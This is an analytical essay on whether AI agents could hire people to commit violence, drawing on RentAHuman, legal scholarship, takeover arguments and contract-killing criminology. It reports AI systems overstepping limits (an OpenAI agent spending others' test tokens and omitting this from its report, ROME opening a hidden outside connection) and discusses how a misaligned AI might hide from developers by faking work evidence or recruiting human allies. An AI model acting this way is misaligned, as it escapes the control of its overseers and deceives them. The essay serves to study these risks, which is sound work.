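# Could AI hire people to commit violence, and how much does it help terrorists?

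## The question and the terms it needs

On 1 February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a website on which AI systems can hire people. Once a developer connects an AI system to the site, the system can search a directory of workers by place and hourly rate, write to a worker directly, or post a paid task for anyone to apply for. The site holds the payment and releases it after the worker does the job and uploads a photograph as proof. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) lists jobs that include picking up parcels, taking photographs and attending meetings. Liteplo's profile on the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes letting AI agents "allocate and orchestrate global labor".

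Some of this may be a publicity stunt. An early news report, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, judged the site to be probably a gimmick, and Becher cites a journalist who looked for work there and found human founders closely managing supposedly independent systems to promote their own companies. But even a gimmick can show that something works. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on AI systems that hire people, points out that software can use a hired person to drive a car, carry a box, talk to someone face to face or find out whether food smells bad. Earlier writers had assumed that these tasks would have to wait for advanced robots.

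The first question is whether an AI system, with or without a person's orders, could cause violence through people it pays or directs. The second is how much AI already helps terrorists who act for themselves. In both cases, software supplies information, planning, encouragement or money, and a person does the physical part that software can't. That person might refuse, bungle the job or go to the police.

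An AI system could play three parts in an act of violence, and treating them as the same causes a lot of confusion. Suppose a man wants a rival's shop burnt down. If he asks a chatbot for advice and sets the fire himself, the AI is an *assistant*. If he tells an AI system to find, brief and pay someone to do it, the AI is an *organiser*. The AI is an *initiator* if nobody wanted a fire, but a shopkeeper told it to raise his sales and it hired someone to burn down a competitor's shop.

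Assistants and organisers serve an *instigator*, the person who wants the act done. An initiator has no instigator and pursues its own goal. ("Goal" here means an outcome that the system's actions steer towards, whether or not the system is conscious.) It can be hard to tell an organiser from an initiator from outside. For example, an attacker might hijack someone else's AI system by planting instructions in a web page that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The system is still an organiser, because the hijacker is its instigator even though its owner ordered nothing.

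### Agents, safeguards and uplift

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines an *AI agent* as a system that adapts as it works through complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. In Krook's example, a chatbot names the best train from Paris to London, while an agent books the seat. As Krook notes, a user has to give the agent card details or a login before it can pay for anything, so when an agent hires someone, a person will normally have at least given it a budget.

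*Safeguards* are measures that make an AI system decline or block dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban some of them. Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. Futurism's *FBI Director Kash Patel Says AI Has Stopped Numerous Violent Attacks*, an article openly hostile to the AI industry, reports that before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's moderation system flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and that the company's leaders debated whether to tell the police and decided against it.

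Most of these measures also assume that the developer still controls the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* doesn't, because anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run or modify a private copy that the developer can't monitor, correct or recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates from common benchmarks that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. It also describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. If both points are right, then when a company builds a refusal into its newest model, a model of similar ability without that refusal would be available in perhaps a year.

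*Uplift* is how much more likely, faster or more harmful an attack becomes with AI than with the means already available, such as web search. If, for example, 5 in 100 would-be attackers can complete some step of a plan with a search engine and 8 in 100 can with a chatbot, the uplift is three percentage points. It would be zero if the chatbot only repeated what the search engine turns up, and negative if its bad advice made more people fail. So an attacker's use of a chatbot does not, by itself, show much about uplift.

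An uplift study measures how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only a baseline, such as the internet without AI. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for what a new model adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. By that measure, a new model can look harmless only because last year's model already gave the same help.

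The idea also applies to hiring. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), a study of tasks posted on RentAHuman, starts from the usual assumption in security research that attackers must find helpers through slow channels such as dark-web forums, encrypted messages and personal contacts. A marketplace that software can use directly removes much of that effort, but human recruiters have already removed a lot of it. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, an investigation into sabotage recruitment over the messaging service Telegram, quotes a source in a German security agency who calls such recruits "cheap, fast and safe". An AI organiser would have to improve on Telegram recruitment, which is much harder than improving on the dark web.

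### What the hired person knows

A *hired person* is someone paid to do a physical task. Some know what the job is and agree to it. Others suspect what it is but take the money without asking. Some are given a false explanation of the task, or none. Others act under threat, for example because they owe a debt or the employer has other leverage over them, and the pay may not be why they do it.

Workers who know that a job is part of a crime can refuse it, raise their price or inform on the employer, but deceived workers can't refuse a crime they don't know about. Criminal law calls a person used in this way an *innocent agent*. Krook's central worry, which Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises, is that an AI agent could split a violent plan into small, legal errands and give each to a different worker. Little on RentAHuman would make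 those workers suspicious. They see a description of the task but not its purpose, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that nearly every post was labelled "human", including those submitted through software.

Deception works far better for the errands before an attack than for the attack itself, because people can usually tell when they are hurting someone. For the violent act, an employer will mostly need someone who knows what the job is, suspects it, or is afraid to refuse.

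A recruit can know what the job is without knowing who the employer is. The German source told OCCRP that low-level recruits often don't know whether they work for organised crime or for a secret service. Homeland Security Newswire's *From Elite Spies to “Gig‑Economy” Operatives*, on Russia's use of paid proxies in Europe, adds that many don't know the real aim of their mission either. The jobs include arson, beatings and kidnappings. Someone who sets a building alight for a stranger on Telegram without knowing why still knows he is committing arson, so he belongs with those who know and agree.

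Children fit these categories badly. A fourteen-year-old who accepts an offer of easy money has agreed in some sense, but hardly in the way an adult does. Europol, the European Union's police agency, says criminals now recruit children on an "industrial scale" (ABC News, *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'*, 2026). Adults can also move from one category to another. A courier who believed the employer's story on the first job may have doubts by the third, and by then the employer can threaten to expose the first two.

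### What counts as terrorism

Terrorism is violence for a political, religious or ideological cause. Legal definitions differ between countries, and many also require an aim to intimidate the public or pressure a government, but the cause separates terrorism from similar crimes. In murder for hire, the client has a private reason, such as revenge or an inheritance, and the killer wants the fee. In mass violence without a cause, the attacker sets out to kill many people but isn't trying to advance a political, religious or ideological goal.

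Whether violence counts as terrorism depends on the instigator's purpose. A teenager with no politics who attacks someone for cash takes part in terrorism if the people paying him have a political aim. If a state pays him to attack a warehouse, most people would call it sabotage, though the boundary is not sharp. This test is hard to apply when an AI initiates the violence. A system that had someone hurt to finish an assigned task would have no political cause in the ordinary sense, so the result could be mass violence without being terrorism.

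An attacker's motive matters less when the question is what a chatbot contributes. An answer about weapons is as useful to a gunman with a personal grudge as to one with an ideology, so shootings with no known ideology still count as evidence about AI as an assistant. They are imperfect evidence because a safeguard that looks for extremist language might detect the ideological gunman but not the one with a grudge.

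### What is publicly documented

The assistant role has the most reported cases. After the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information on timing, place and weapons, according to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026). The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI. Futurism lists further allegations, including a claim by South Korean investigators that a serial killer planned murders with ChatGPT's help. An official disclosure is stronger evidence than a claim in a lawsuit, but neither shows what the attacker would have managed without the chatbot.

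An older British case shows how hard it can be to classify a chatbot's role. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a companion chatbot had told him that his plan was wise and that he could do it. The judge accepted that this encouragement had influenced him but also found, as Help Net Security notes, that Chail had intended to kill before the conversations began, which makes the chatbot an assistant.

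None of the documented cases for the organiser role involves physical violence. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People directed the agent, which broke into computers but hired nobody. On RentAHuman, by contrast, Mehta and Deshkumar found people using software to hire strangers in bulk for fraud.

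Russia's campaign in Europe involves both AI and recruited saboteurs. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, describes Russian-linked users who used Claude for computer intrusions and for drone-swarm software, while people kept setting the goals. It also describes Moscow's growing reliance on inexperienced, replaceable saboteurs, though in its account people still recruit them.

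No confirmed case is known, as of autumn 2026, in which an AI system recruited people for violence on no person's orders.

The closest case is an allegation. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, sued Google over his son's death. According to the lawsuit, as Fortune (2026) reports it, Gavalas thought of Google's chatbot Gemini as his wife. He became convinced that it had a mind of its own and was being held captive in a warehouse close to Miami airport. The family also alleges that in September 2025 he went to the area with knives, on the chatbot's instructions, to intercept a truck and leave no witnesses (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). No truck came, and he attacked no one. He later killed himself.

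If the account is accurate, the chatbot came up with the violent missions, which would make it an initiator. It would take the full conversations to tell whether it did or whether it was elaborating on beliefs that Gavalas brought to it. The reports mention no hiring or payment. The suit describes a chatbot's hold over one deluded user, which is quite different from finding strangers and paying them.

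AI agents have certainly gone beyond their instructions in computing tasks. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) covers agents that hacked without human supervision, and Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports a similar incident in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Evidence that agents have hired people unprompted is thinner. Mehta and Deshkumar point to two RentAHuman accounts whose posts look automated, one of them apparently a coding assistant outsourcing parts of its work, but they couldn't rule out that a person was behind either account.

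That difficulty limits what we can conclude from the lack of a confirmed case. A person who posts a task through the site's software interface can leave the same trace as an agent acting alone, and the worker who takes the job has no reliable way to tell which one posted it.

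## The case that an AI could cause violence through people it pays

The case starts from the fact that software can already hire strangers. It doesn't depend on robots, consciousness or a machine far cleverer than any human. Its defenders word it in different ways, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Software can act on the physical world through people's bodies, so it doesn't need a robot.
2. An AI system can get hold of money and communicate with strangers.
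3. Some people will do harmful work for pay without knowing who is paying them.
4. Someone planning harm can divide the plan into tasks that each look harmless.
5. An AI system can run many such contacts at once, at low cost.

If all five premises are true, an AI system could find, brief and pay people whose combined work causes someone's death. The premises don't show whether an AI system would do this, on orders or otherwise.

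The first premise is that an AI system could act like a remote worker. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a future AI that has no body but has every interface available to a person working online, so it could order materials and give people directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill us all. On the book's companion website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* gives the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Such a boss, though, usually has a reputation and loyal associates outside, which an unknown account on a job site lacks. The same page mentions a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Nobody paid them or asked them to do anything wrong,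 so the episode shows only that software can get people to go somewhere.

An organiser can get money from the instigator, but an initiator has to divert a budget it was given for another purpose, or earn or steal the money. There is some evidence that agents will take resources without permission. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an OpenAI model that needed tokens to finish a task on a cryptocurrency test network in June 2026. When it couldn't get them in the normal way, it searched for accounts it could unlock and spent the tokens in one of them. The tokens had no cash value, and the model wrote in its reasoning that they were effectively abandoned, so this was much less serious than stealing real money.

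Krook's example is ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. He says it illegally hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* gives a more careful account, in which ROME diverted graphics processors meant for its own training and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Its developers called this a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. ROME did not hire anyone in either account.

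The third premise comes from human crime. If a recruit on Telegram will burn down a warehouse for an employer he knows nothing about, he may care little whether the employer is software. Krook adds that an agent can persuade people as well as pay them. It has the same conversational abilities as a chatbot, and chatbots have persuaded people to do things without paying them.

The fourth premise is Krook's worry that a violent plan could be split into legal errands, which he illustrates with a terrorist plot. Help Net Security extends the idea to other jobs that raise no alarm, such as photographing a building or registering a company, which one AI system could coordinate and pay for "from one wallet". Splitting up a plan can also deceive an AI agent. The hackers who used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 hid their purpose from it partly by giving it the operation in innocent-looking pieces.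 But Krook's list of errands doesn't include the attack itself, and none of his imagined workers hurts anyone.

The fifth premise matters because a recruiter needs only one person to say yes. If a recruiter approaches *n* people, a share *p* of whom would accept a particular violent job, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 200 (an invented figure), that chance is about 5 percent for 10 people and over 99 percent for 1,000. Software can hold a thousand conversations, which a human recruiter can't easily do. If *p* is instead the share who would call the police, the same formula gives the chance of approaching at least one of them, which is one reason to doubt the whole scheme.

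### Which roles need which premises

An assistant needs none of the five, since the user supplies both the body and the money. They matter for the other two roles.

An organiser needs the first three. The third matters most, because an employer can rarely trick someone into carrying out the attack itself. Splitting the plan helps with errands before the attack, but a simple attack may not require any. An organiser could also manage one attack without running many contacts at once, but if an AI couldn't do that, it is less clear why anyone would use one instead of a phone.

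An initiator needs everything that an organiser needs, plus a way to pay people that no instigator has arranged. It also needs a reason to turn to violence when nobody has asked it to, which is not among the five premises. All five could be true even if no AI system ever turned to violence unasked.

### From superintelligence to odd jobs

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the idea of an AI takeover to a wide readership, is about machines far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on what such a machine could do, lists making money to spend on taking over the world as one possibility. It also outlines a takeover in which the AI prepares in secret while pretending to be nice. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. But a commenter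 in the reading group thought a system might need only a lot of money and about human-level skill at persuasion to get AI researchers to help it.

In a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, former charity researcher Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous without being superintelligent if there were enough of them. He imagines systems that can do roughly what a person can do from a computer. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a combined 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for the developer to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

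Karnofsky answers the objection that these AIs would have no bodies partly by saying that they could "recruit human allies". The AIs might do this through deception, threats, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment once they are in charge. In his story, the allies mainly serve as front men who rent buildings and servers in their own names, so that the AIs have somewhere to run that other people can't easily shut down. The weapons come later, from research, robots and hacked equipment.

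On their site If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could get outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking users for help". They suggest that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", in which case the humans would provide the physical labor and the lab while the AI provided nearly all the skill.

Krook's argument requires a much less capable AI. He writes about "relatively simple AI agents" of the kind people can use now, hiring gig workers on sites such as Fiverr, Upwork and RentAHuman. Apart from the short terrorism illustration, he mostly discusses smaller crimes such as fraud, robbery and hacking. He names terrorist attacks, incitement to violence and attacks on infrastructure as subjects for future research.

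Bostrom and Karnofsky, who expect the most deaths, don't rely on paid attackers. Krook does rely on paid workers, but has mostly considered crimes other than violence. The argument that an AI could cause violence through people it pays combines Bostrom and Karnofsky's worry about AI systems acting against people with the labour market Krook describes and the willing recruits found in ordinary organised crime. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it would be misleading to cite Bostrom or Karnofsky as having made it.

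### Krook's three scenarios

Krook opens his paper with three situations, which differ in what the human user wanted.

**An agent exceeds a lawful instruction.** A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". Weeks later he is horrified to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme, with a registered company and regular meetings run by people it hired on Fiverr. Krook thinks this could happen because the instruction was vague, the system made errors, or it was trying too hard to be helpful. The agent is an initiator here, unless a hijacker planted a criminal instruction.

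An experiment supports the early part of this story. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of simulated small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Losing money could change which tools the agents used and how often, and their ways of escaping financial trouble were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. The agents chose from tools the researchers had provided, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would think of a crime unaided. Outside the laboratory, Krook cites a programmer who says an AI agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Both examples involve an ordinary goal and a harmful way of pursuing it. Violence would be a much bigger step, and neither example shows how likely an agent is to take it.

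**The user is anonymous and nobody knows what they wanted.** Someone could run an agent through a shell company or a disguised connection, or use an open-weight model that doesn't require an account. If a crime follows, investigators who don't have the user's instructions can't tell whether the agent obeyed or exceeded them. Krook borrows a comparison between such agents and dead satellites that people launched and forgot. The hired person may be the only human anyone can identify, and the messages on their phone may be the best remaining evidence of what the user or the agent intended.

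**A user orders a team of agents to commit a crime.** The user instructs one agent, which passes parts of the job to other agents, and those agents hire the people. Krook compares this to a terrorist organisation made up of cells that each know only their own part. The AI still has the organiser role, but with more layers, and the fourth premise now applies to the AI systems as well as the workers. If the agents come from different companies, each developer may see too little of the plan to recognise it. Krook also cites research suggesting that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, so a team could drift from its order into something the user never wanted.

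The body of the paper adds the cases of a user who deliberately defeats an AI's safeguards to commit a crime and a group of users who give it instructions with no one in charge. Krook separates all these cases to work out who would be legally responsible, but they are just as useful for working out what an AI would have to do. When a user orders the crime, the AI has to obey or have safeguards weak enough to defeat, while an AI that exceeds its instructions has to arrive at the crime on its own.

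### When the AI has to hide from its developer

A misaligned AI that wanted someone dead would have to avoid the police, as a human instigator does, and also get past its developer, who may be able to read its messages, retrain it or switch it off. This makes money harder to get, because a payment from the user's account leaves a record. Running a thousand conversations at once is also less of an advantage than it seemed, because each one gives the developer a chance to notice.

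Karnofsky suggests two ways around this. AI systems might find security holes in the company's servers and fake evidence that they are doing their assigned work. Or their human allies could rent servers elsewhere, which would officially belong to people. Under the second plan, the AI's first recruits would give it servers to run on, and violence would become useful only later, if at all.

Karnofsky also compares his AIs to rebels, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they have a real chance of winning. By that reasoning, a misaligned AI with long-term plans would have good reason not to pay for a stabbing, because it would gain very little and a murder investigation could expose it. Krook's runaway money-maker has no such plans and may not hide anything. Its owner discovers the pyramid scheme just by coming back to check. If an AI ever has a single person attacked on its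 own initiative, it seems more likely to be a careless agent like Krook's than one with long-term plans.

Concealment doesn't have to be part of a larger plan, though. The OpenAI model that spent someone else's test tokens left their source out of its final report. The omission might have been deliberate or careless, but either way readers of the report had no warning. According to Tom's Guide, the company discovered the incident on 25 September, three months after it happened. ROME's developers learned of its behaviour because a cloud firewall detected a burst of security violations, but a message offering a stranger a day's work wouldn't set off that kind of alarm.

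### One attack and mass harm

A single attack requires one willing person who has a means of violence and already knows how to use it. Hiring more people produces more attacks of the same size. For example, a hundred paid arsonists can light a hundred fires. That would be a terrible campaign, and the five premises would be enough to make it possible if the recruits stayed quiet. But killing very large numbers of people takes more than hiring many attackers.

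Violence on a much larger scale than a stabbing would require a weapon or plan whose effects go far beyond the number of people carrying it out, and somebody, human or AI, with the skill to make it work. The preparations would have to stay secret for longer, often with more people involved who could reveal them. The authorities would also have to fail to contain the harm once it began. The five premises don't establish any of this. For example, a worker who can deliver a parcel to a laboratory might not be able to do anything useful inside it.

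Yudkowsky and Soares assume a superintelligence with the necessary skill, so their argument depends on whether anyone builds one. Karnofsky relies instead on the number of AIs. He is also describing something larger than an attack, because by "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument requires AI systems that are safe from shutdown, can build up resources to rival humanity's, and cooperate with each other against people. Some critics expect rival companies' and governments' AIs to keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs sided with one another. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to his post, tentatively concludes that his picture of hundreds of millions of AIs turning on their employer leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of the world.

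Someone could therefore think that an AI agent could soon pay for a beating and still consider the takeover stories far-fetched. Someone else might believe that almost nobody would commit murder for an anonymous account but worry about Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, because the two laboratory assistants in it don't know what they are making and so never have to agree to hurt anyone.

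## The case that the hiring would fail

Even if software can write to strangers and pay them, one can doubt that anyone would get hurt. Most of the strangers would refuse. A few would go to the police, and many of those who said yes would keep the money and do nothing, or bungle the job. People who try to hire killers already have these problems, and an AI system would have others as well.

This case has to be pieced together, because the criminologists who have studied contract killing wrote about human clients, and the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe say very little about hiring.

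### Who says yes

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to making this case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Committing a violent crime for a stranger is a clear example. They also think that existing tests of AI persuasion are weak evidence about how it would do on dangerous tasks. In one set of tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, donate a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

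The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's broader theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. But even if they are right about persuasion, an AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion to hire someone. Human recruiters already talk people into arson, so an AI that was only as persuasive could still get someone hurt.

A simpler objection, that hardly anyone would commit violence for an ordinary sum of money, may be wrong about the money. In CBS News' *Murder-for-hire*, the sociologist James Black, who researched roughly 30 cases, says that as little as $500 could be enough. A 2003 study by Jenny Mouzos and John Venditto for the Australian Institute of Criminology covered contract killings known to Australian police between 1989 and 2002. In the plots that failed, the average offer was about 16,500 Australian dollars and the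 lowest was 500. A high price doesn't guarantee success. In 2013 Dino Guglielmelli, a Los Angeles millionaire, discussed paying $80,000 for his wife's murder over lunch with a man who had already told the police.

People willing to commit violence for money seem to be rare rather than expensive, so a client's main difficulty is knowing whom to ask. Mouzos and Venditto describe three usual routes: a friend acts as go-between, the client approaches a known killer, or the client asks someone with a violent past. All three depend on knowing things about people that a directory of gig workers doesn't list.

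Those who accept the job often do it badly. The psychologist Louis Schlesinger, whose work the Australian study draws on, found that amateurs appear to carry out most contract murders in the United States. He describes them as unstable people with some criminal history, whose killings tend to be impulsive and badly planned.

### Who tells the police

Mouzos and Venditto counted 77 plots that failed. Police learned of 75 of them because a witness or informant came forward, and the records don't show how they learned of the other two. Police went on to run a covert operation in 38 of the 75 cases and relied on the witness in the other 37.

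An undercover officer may pose as the killer. The Los Angeles Times' *This ‘Hired Gun’ Takes Aim at Murder Plots* reported in 1997 that American police departments were increasingly training officers to do this. So a client who gets past the informants may still end up hiring a police officer.

Human clients also back out. Michael Staley, the detective in the Guglielmelli case, told CBS News that he had investigated 128 murder-for-hire cases in 16 years and that about one in six was a real threat. Many clients changed their minds after a few weeks or only wanted the person hurt. An AI system might not back out, which would remove one reason human plots fail.

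The Australian figures show how police discovered the plots they know about. They don't show what share of people report an offer to kill someone, because a person who refuses and keeps quiet doesn't appear in police files. Some unreported plots succeed. The study includes 66 incidents in which the killing went ahead, and 34 were unsolved when the researchers collected their data.

None of the failed plots had an organised-crime motive, while 80 percent of the killings with that motive were unsolved. Mouzos and Venditto attribute the lack of failed plots to the professionalism of these killings and to members' reluctance to help police. How often people report an offer therefore depends heavily on who receives it. An AI might meet many informants if it advertised to ordinary gig workers and few if it could reach hardened criminals, but hardened criminals are harder for a stranger to reach.

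### A race between acceptance and reporting

Suppose an AI offers a violent job to one person at a time. Each person accepts with probability *a*, reports the offer with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. One report ends the plot. If someone ignores the offer, the AI moves on to the next person, so the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is *a*/(*a* + *r*).

If 1 percent of the people contacted accept and 5 percent report the offer, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports it is 1/6, or about 17 percent. If the plot needs three recruits, the chance that all three accept before anyone reports it falls to about 0.5 percent. But if only 0.1 percent report it, the chances are about 91 percent for one recruit and 75 percent for three.

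Contacting more people helps only up to a point. If 1 percent of people accept and 5 percent report the approach, the chance of finding one recruit before a report is about 8 percent after ten approaches and 16 percent after fifty. It never exceeds 17 percent, even after a million approaches. An AI's ability to hold a thousand conversations at once therefore matters much less than how often people report it.

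The assumption that one report ends the plot favours the doubters. A report can lead to the arrest of a person trying to hire a killer, but a report about an AI might lead only to a closed account, and the AI could open another. Police might also read a report too late to prevent the attack. If just one report in ten stopped the plot, a reporting rate of 5 percent would have the same effect as a rate of 0.5 percent, and the chance of finding one recruit would rise from 17 to 67 percent.

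It isn't clear whether people would report an AI's offer more or less often than a human's. They might report it more often because they owe no loyalty to a stranger online and have the offer in writing. Agreements between clients and killers are typically verbal, according to *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020). But many people would probably take the AI's message for a joke or a scam and delete it.

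### Frauds

Some people who accept the job would not intend to do it. The clearest evidence comes from dark-web sites that advertise hired killers. Chris Monteiro, a British researcher, hacked Besa Mafia, one of the best-known of these sites, and found hundreds of orders for killings. He told Oxygen, "They are all scams without exception." According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police investigate dark web murderer-for-hire contracts* (2025), hacked data from Besa Mafia named at least seven Dutch targets. Clients had paid in four cases, but none of the seven is known to have been attacked.

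The British police's ROCU Network announced in January 2026 that two suspects had been arrested in Romania over a similar site, Online Killers Marketplace. None of its services were genuine, but police forces had successfully prosecuted people who tried to use it.

Roddy and Holt are more cautious than Monteiro. They studied 24 websites advertising hired violence, 20 of them on the dark web, and thought the sellers' efforts to look legitimate counted against the claim that every advert was false. But they didn't test whether anyone would carry out an attack, and they acknowledged that the high prices could be a sign of fraud. The low-end killings were advertised at about $23,300 on average, more than earlier studies had found for killings arranged in person. A buyer had no way to check the sellers' claims and little recourse if a seller took the money and disappeared.

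On these sites, the supposed killer advertises and the client pays. An AI posting a job would be the one advertising, but it would still be paying a stranger under an agreement that no court would enforce. Withholding the money until the job is done, as RentAHuman does, would help, but a dishonest worker could fake the photograph used as proof.

Fraud also lowers the odds calculated above. If only one in five people who accept would really do the job, the useful acceptance rate is 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent. The chance of finding a genuine recruit before someone reports the offer then falls from 91 to 67 percent if 0.1 percent of the people approached report it, and from 17 to about 4 percent if 5 percent do. These figures hold only if the AI can tell when someone has cheated it and will try again.

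### What an AI employer lacks

Trust makes contract killing cheaper. Roddy and Holt cite the economist Samuel Cameron's suggestion that some low fees are closer to gifts between people who know each other. An AI has no such relationships and nobody to vouch for it. A worker considering its offer has to wonder whether the account belongs to a fraudster who won't pay or to the police.

An AI would also have trouble threatening recruits. A gang can beat up a recruit who takes the money and talks, but an AI would have to hire someone else to do that, and would face the same problems with them. It could threaten to expose the recruit instead, but carrying out that threat might also expose the plot.

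An AI also can't inspect the work in person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research on AI agents up to the end of August 2026. It found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that they could reliably finish tasks, recover from mistakes or have their work independently verified. The review covers software, robots and laboratories rather than hired people, but a worker who might be lying seems at least as hard to check. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh of the US Government Accountability Office points out that an AI can't go to the store for you, though a person it hired could.

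Payments leave records too. *Dark web hitman identified through crypto-analysis* (Dissent, 2021) describes how Europol helped Italian police find a man suspected of paying about €10,000 in bitcoin to have his ex-girlfriend killed. Investigators traced the payment to the company that had sold him the currency. Records are less useful when the client works through other people. S-RM (2026), a consultancy, says that chains of intermediaries in the trade in hired violence protect instigators from the legal risks that the attackers face. It also says that the attackers are often inexperienced and don't know the area or the victim.

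The threat of prison may deter a person from using an AI to organise violence. If the AI initiates the violence itself, there is no human instigator to deter in this way. Payment records could still lead police or the developer to the AI, though perhaps only after someone had been hurt.

### People who don't know there is anything to report

The best reply to the doubters is that people who are deceived about a job don't know there is anything to report. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with AI models, which may be asked to write a persuasive email with no information about whether it will be used for marketing or to steal someone's password.

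The doubters can answer that each extra errand adds another way for the plan to fail. Suppose a plan needs all ten of its errands done, each worker has a 90 percent chance of doing theirs properly, and the failures are independent. The plan then has only about a 35 percent chance of working. Hiring two people for each errand would raise that to about 90 percent, but then twenty people could notice something odd. These numbers are also invented, and a real plan might include an errand that two people can't both do.

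Workers who don't know the purpose of a job can't use their judgement when something unexpected happens. If they later recognise the building in news of an attack, they can report what they were hired to do. Their report may come too late to stop the first attack, but it makes a second one harder.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back. But they argue that society can still block the physical steps of an attack. Their example is a biological attack, which requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Suppliers can screen orders even if the person placing them is innocent.

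Splitting up the work therefore helps little with a beating and most with an attack that needs a lot of preparation, provided the errands are simple and nobody checks them too closely.

### Evidence that would change minds

The most useful evidence would be how many people receive an offer of violent work from a stranger online, how many accept, and how many tell someone in time to prevent the violence. The closest comparison is with criminals who recruit through messaging apps. If their recruits regularly commit violence for employers they have never met, and police mostly find out afterwards, the case that AI hiring would fail is much weaker. If recruits mostly back out, cheat or go to the police, people who fear AI hiring will need to explain why software would do better than experienced criminals.

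Evidence about the AI systems could also change minds on either side. There is more reason to worry if agents can find suitable workers, explain a job, detect when someone has lied about finishing it, and arrange a replacement without a person's help, and less if they keep paying for work that nobody did. The number of people who would accept an offer doesn't matter if the AI system reliably refuses to write it.

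## Two views of AI as a helper to terrorists

An attacker who commits the violence himself doesn't have to hire anyone, so he avoids the informants, frauds and incompetent recruits an AI organiser would face. He needs a chatbot only to answer his questions. Both sides accept that terrorists use AI and that safeguards sometimes fail, but they disagree about how much AI helps.

Three people have argued most prominently that AI already makes a serious difference to terrorists. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Maggie Hassan is the Democratic senator due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*,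 she thinks the threat is "no longer theoretical".

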